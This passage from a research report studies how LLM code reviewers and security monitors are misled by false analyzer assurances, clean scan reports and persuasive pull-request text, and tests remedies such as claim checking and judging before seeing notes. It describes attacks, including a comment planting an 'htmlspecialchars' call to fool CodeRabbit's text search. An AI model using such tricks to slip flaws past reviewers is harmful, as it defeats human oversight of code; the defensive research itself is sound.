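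The failed replication leaves open whether the rewording helps. The 95% confidence interval for the gain, calculated from the published counts, runs from roughly −4 to +19 points, which includes both no effect and the original 18 points. The rewording may well help a little, but the evidence doesn't yet justify relying on it.

The researchers then changed their procedure. They compared new presentations only on the development set, chose one by a rule they had fixed beforehand, and tested it once on 300 pairs they had not used before.

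### Checking each claim in a separate call

The presentation they chose was verify-show. It moves the checking out of the audit and works as follows:

1. The pipeline splits the notes into single claims, such as the claim that line 12 checks for negative numbers. It sends them to the model with the numbered function.
2. The model labels each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear, using only the code, and quotes the lines that settle it. It doesn't judge whether the function is vulnerable.
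3. The pipeline rewrites the notes. It keeps confirmed claims, marks unclear ones as not confirmed by the code, and moves refuted ones to a separate list. The heading of that list states that the code contradicts these claims and tells the model not to rely on them.
4. In a new call, the model audits the function with the rewritten notes and gives its verdict.

In the final test, 141 vulnerable functions had false assurances. The table shows the results for both models.

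| Model | Detection, ordinary notes → verify-show | Gained | Lost | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 54% → 66% | 23 | 6 | 0.002 |
| qwen-plus | 78% → 84% | 15 | 7 | 0.13 |

deepseek-chat disputed a note in 114 of the 141 answers, up from 56, and its accuracy with true notes stayed the same. qwen-plus disputed notes no more often than before. With true notes, its detection fell by 5 points, which could also be noise (*p* = 0.11). The method doubles the number of calls, although the checking call is short.

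For deepseek-chat, verify-show did more than undo the deference. In this test, false assurances had lowered the model's detection by only about 6 points compared with true notes, but verify-show raised it by 12. This is probably because the researchers wrote each false assurance to describe a missing check as present, so listing it as contradicted by the code reveals which check is missing.

This would also explain why showing the refuted claims worked better than withholding them on the development set. Liu and Gao think an explicit correction influences the model more than the absence of a claim, which also fits the results. Which explanation is right matters for production analyzers, because their wrong guarantees may concern operations unrelated to the flaw. Refuting such a guarantee would give the model little information about where the flaw is.

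The checking call can also mislead the auditor, because deepseek-chat tends to reject correct concerns. Verify-show will therefore sometimes mark an accurate warning as contradicted by the code. That didn't lower accuracy here, perhaps because true notes had hardly helped to begin with. With a more informative analyzer, rejecting accurate warnings could reduce accuracy more.

### Judging before the notes arrive

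In the judge-first format, the model audits the function before it sees the analyzer's notes. A second message supplies the notes and describes the tool as "sometimes wrong". The model should quote the code behind any note that bears on its verdict, and keep that verdict unless a note it has confirmed gives a concrete reason to change it. Liu and Gao compare this to cognitive forcing, in which people have to decide before they see a computer's recommendation.

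Having the model judge first was the only one of the eight presentations that made true notes measurably more useful. When the model saw everything the analyzer reported, its accuracy was 5 points higher than with the ordinary presentation (*p* = 0.023). Detection under false assurances also rose by 5 points, less than one might expect from a model that has already given its verdict. Judging first can help only with flaws that the model finds unaided, and the model may still change its verdict on those in the second round. The researchers did not run this presentation on the final test set, where its gains could shrink as those from rewording did.

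The instruction to keep the earlier verdict may matter as much as the order. The pilot on 30 pairs used a simpler follow-up request to revisit the verdict in light of the analyzer's concerns. The model changed seven verdicts, five of them by wrongly flagging a patched function it had cleared.

### Removing or distrusting text from the code's author

Alexopoulos and colleagues tried to counter persuasive text by removing it from the 32 pull requests that had got known vulnerabilities past Claude Code or CodeRabbit. Removing only the description made the reviewer reject 16 of them. Removing the commit message and code comments as well made it reject 12 more. The reviewers also accepted the last four changes when the text was neutral.

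The two reviewers relied on different parts of the text. Removing the description was enough in 12 of 17 cases for Claude Code but only 4 of 15 for CodeRabbit. An overseer who removes only one source of reassurance may therefore leave in place the one that influences the reviewer.

An earlier March 2026 version of the paper also tested instructions. Telling GitHub Copilot to ignore the metadata (the text accompanying the code change) restored detection in all 12 affected cases. For an autonomous reviewer, removing the description restored it in 11 of 16 cases. Adding an instruction raised detection to 16 of 17 (94%), although some reviews still cited the metadata.

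These instructions worked better than those in the analyzer experiments, perhaps because the task was easier. According to the latest version of the paper, Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 changes with neutral text, and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16. These reviewers could usually recognize the problem once they disregarded the persuasion, whereas deepseek-chat often missed flaws even when given true notes.

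Thornton tried a skeptical prompt that told models to treat all comments as untrusted and judge only the executable code. Under the plain prompt, false approvals coincided with 14 "induced misses", flaws that the five commercial models detected without comments but missed with them. The skeptical prompt reduced these to four, while a prompt that made the models list data sources and trace where the data went reduced them only to ten.

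The drop from 14 misses to four is encouraging, but it's hard to attribute to less deference. Under the plain prompt, the same models also gained 13 detections when the false approvals were present, so most of the 14 misses were probably random changes. A prompt that made the answers more consistent would also reduce the misses, even if the comments had never misled the models.

Thornton also warns against deleting comments, because DeepSeek's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% without them. But a program with its comments deleted is identical to the version that never had any, so this is the same non-significant gap as in the main experiment. It is only weak evidence that deleting comments lowers detection.

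### Checking the reasons behind a verdict

VulnSAGE, the alert filter built by Chen and colleagues, checks the model's reasons. In one example, an analyzer warns that a program may use part of a data structure before initializing it, and the model replies that a helper function has already initialized it. The system lets the model judge whether that initialization is enough. But the reply also depends on the program passing this structure to the helper, and on the helper initializing the right part of it.

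The system looks up both assumptions in a graph of the program, and a model that has confused one structure with another can then correct the citation. On a set of alerts about the image library libtiff, the system wrongly accepted 4 false alarms with this check and 14 without it.

A check that only searches for text is easier to fool. In one attack by Alexopoulos and colleagues, CodeRabbit searched a code change for a call to `htmlspecialchars` on a particular field. This function makes text safe to display on a web page. The attacker had put that exact call in a comment, so the search found a match and CodeRabbit accepted the change, although the program still displayed the field unsafely. A check of program structure like VulnSAGE's should not make this mistake, because a comment isn't part of the program's operations. The checking call in verify-show might make it, because it uses a language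 model.

### Why these remedies do not fit a clean report

Verify-show needs claims to check. If the analyzer reported "0 findings", the first call would have an empty list, and the audit would go ahead exactly as before. VulnSAGE starts from an alert, so it would have nothing to do.

A skeptical prompt suits a clean report poorly, for a different reason. The report is usually accurate, and the danger is that the model will draw a wrong conclusion from it, such as that the invoice function must be checking permissions. Distrust is useful against a false approval in a comment because the comment itself is wrong.

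Before judging the code, the monitor could list the flaws it treats as ruled out by the clean report, and a separate call could check each claim against the code. Nobody has tested this. These checks would amount to searching the function for each type of flaw, which the monitor should be doing anyway.

### Three options for clean reports

No experiment has compared ways of presenting a clean analyzer report, so the case for each of these options is inferred from studies of other inputs.

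The overseer can **withhold clean reports** by sending alerts to the monitor, or to a separate triage step, and sending nothing when there are no alerts. The monitor then can't anchor on a clean result. Products that pass scanner results to the model, such as CodeRabbit, would have to change.

Withholding a clean report from the monitor discards any evidence it provides that the code is safe. A clean report provides almost no such evidence for Semgrep and Bandit on SecEvalPlus, but it provides a lot for CodeQL on the OWASP Benchmark, where a monitor without the report would probably raise more false alarms. An overseer who has measured the analyzer's miss rate on similar code could instead take the clean report into account after the monitor has given its estimate.

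However, withholding the analyzer's result works only if the monitor has no other way to learn it. If the monitor's instructions say that any analyzer findings will appear below the code, it can infer from a blank space there that the analyzer found nothing. A monitor that can open the analyzer's log can also read the result there.

**The monitor first judges the code alone**, then receives "0 findings" and may reconsider. The overseer can compare the two verdicts to measure the effect of the clean report on every code change. Some verdicts would change on a second reading anyway, so a fair comparison would send "results pending" instead of the clean report for a random share of the code changes.

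The overseer also has to decide whether the monitor may change its verdict from "vulnerable" to "safe" after seeing a clean report. Allowing this means the monitor can drop a correct finding at this stage. If the change is forbidden, a clean report has no useful role in the second round, and the overseer might as well reveal only alerts.

**The report can state which rules ran and what they cannot detect.** For the invoice function, it might read: "Semgrep ran 225 rules and raised no alerts. None of them covers permission checks." This addresses the likely mistake and keeps the legitimate information. But the evidence suggests that models may not act on such statements. Yang and colleagues found that labelling a tool's reliability as low barely changed how often models adopted its results, and printing the contradicting line next to a false assurance had no effect.

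A coverage statement could also make models trust the covered part too much. The notes in the analyzer experiment came with a legend that called the analysis exact for the function's own code, and some models accepted false claims about that code. CodeQL's overflow queries caught nothing in the 90 programs in *Broken by Default*, so "checked for integer overflow" would be a poor description of that result. The analyzer's report should state that the rules raised no alerts and, where someone has measured it, how often they miss that type of flaw.

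Turning the gaps into a task, such as "Find out who is allowed to call this function", would probably help, because models used contradicting evidence mainly when asked to check. This is also risky, because the checklist in the pilot led deepseek-chat to call more functions safe.

Withholding the analyzer's output is the safest choice when the analyzer is weak on the code being reviewed, because this method depends least on how the model behaves. Stating the analyzer's coverage depends most on the model's behavior, so it needs testing on the particular monitor before anyone relies on it.

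### When adding an analyzer pays

Even if clean reports make a monitor less careful, the analyzer may catch enough flaws on its own to make up for it. Let *r* be the analyzer's recall, *d* the monitor's detection rate without an analyzer, and *d′* its detection rate after a clean report. The analyzer catches a share *r* of the flaws. The monitor then reviews the remaining 1 − *r* with a clean report and detects a share *d′* of those. The combination beats the monitor alone if

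$$r + (1 - r)\,d' > d$$

which rearranges to

$$r > \frac{d - d'}{1 - d'}$$

With deepseek-chat's figures from the main experiment, *d* = 0.75 and *d′* = 0.64, the threshold is 0.11/0.36, or about 31%. These values only illustrate the formula, because they come from comparing true notes with false ones, not a missing report with a clean one.

The next table applies them to detection rates from earlier in this report. The last column assumes that the monitor never sees clean reports, so its detection rate stays at 75%.

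| Analyzer and code | *r* | Combined detection, clean reports shown | Combined detection, clean reports withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep and Bandit, SecEvalPlus (highest rate) | 5.6% | 66.0% | 76.4% |
| CodeQL, 130 catalogued vulnerabilities | 20% | 71.2% | 80.0% |
| CodeQL, generated samples with human labels | 34% | 76.2% | 83.5% |
| Semgrep, generated samples with human labels | 54% | 83.4% | 88.5% |

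If the monitor saw clean reports, the analyzers in the first two rows would make the team do worse than the monitor alone. Withholding clean reports makes *d′* equal to *d* and the threshold zero, so every analyzer in the table helps.

The formula assumes that someone acts on every true alert. If a language model filters the alerts before they reach the monitor, it removes some true ones, and the monitor gets a clean report for those flaws too. A filter that kept 78% of true alerts, as the best agent on the OWASP Benchmark did, would raise the required recall from 31% to 39%.

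It also assumes that the flaws the analyzer misses are no harder for the monitor than the ones it catches. In practice, both may find the same easy flaws. Let *c* be the monitor's unaided detection rate on flaws the analyzer catches, and let *m* and *m′* be its rates on the others without and with a clean report. The analyzer adds the flaws it catches that the monitor would have missed. It costs the flaws that the monitor stops finding after a clean report. Adding it pays if

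$$r\,(1 - c) > (1 - r)\,(m - m')$$

If the monitor already finds 90% of the flaws that the analyzer catches, and a clean report lowers the monitor's detection of the flaws that the analyzer misses by the same 11 points, the analyzer needs a recall of at least 52%. An analyzer is therefore more useful if it catches flaws that the monitor tends to miss.

Neither formula accounts for false alarms. A monitor that flags every function has a detection rate of 100%, so the threshold is also 100%, and even an excellent analyzer would fail the test. A team using the formula should count a detection only when the monitor identifies the actual flaw, and should measure *d′* on flaws that its own analyzer missed.
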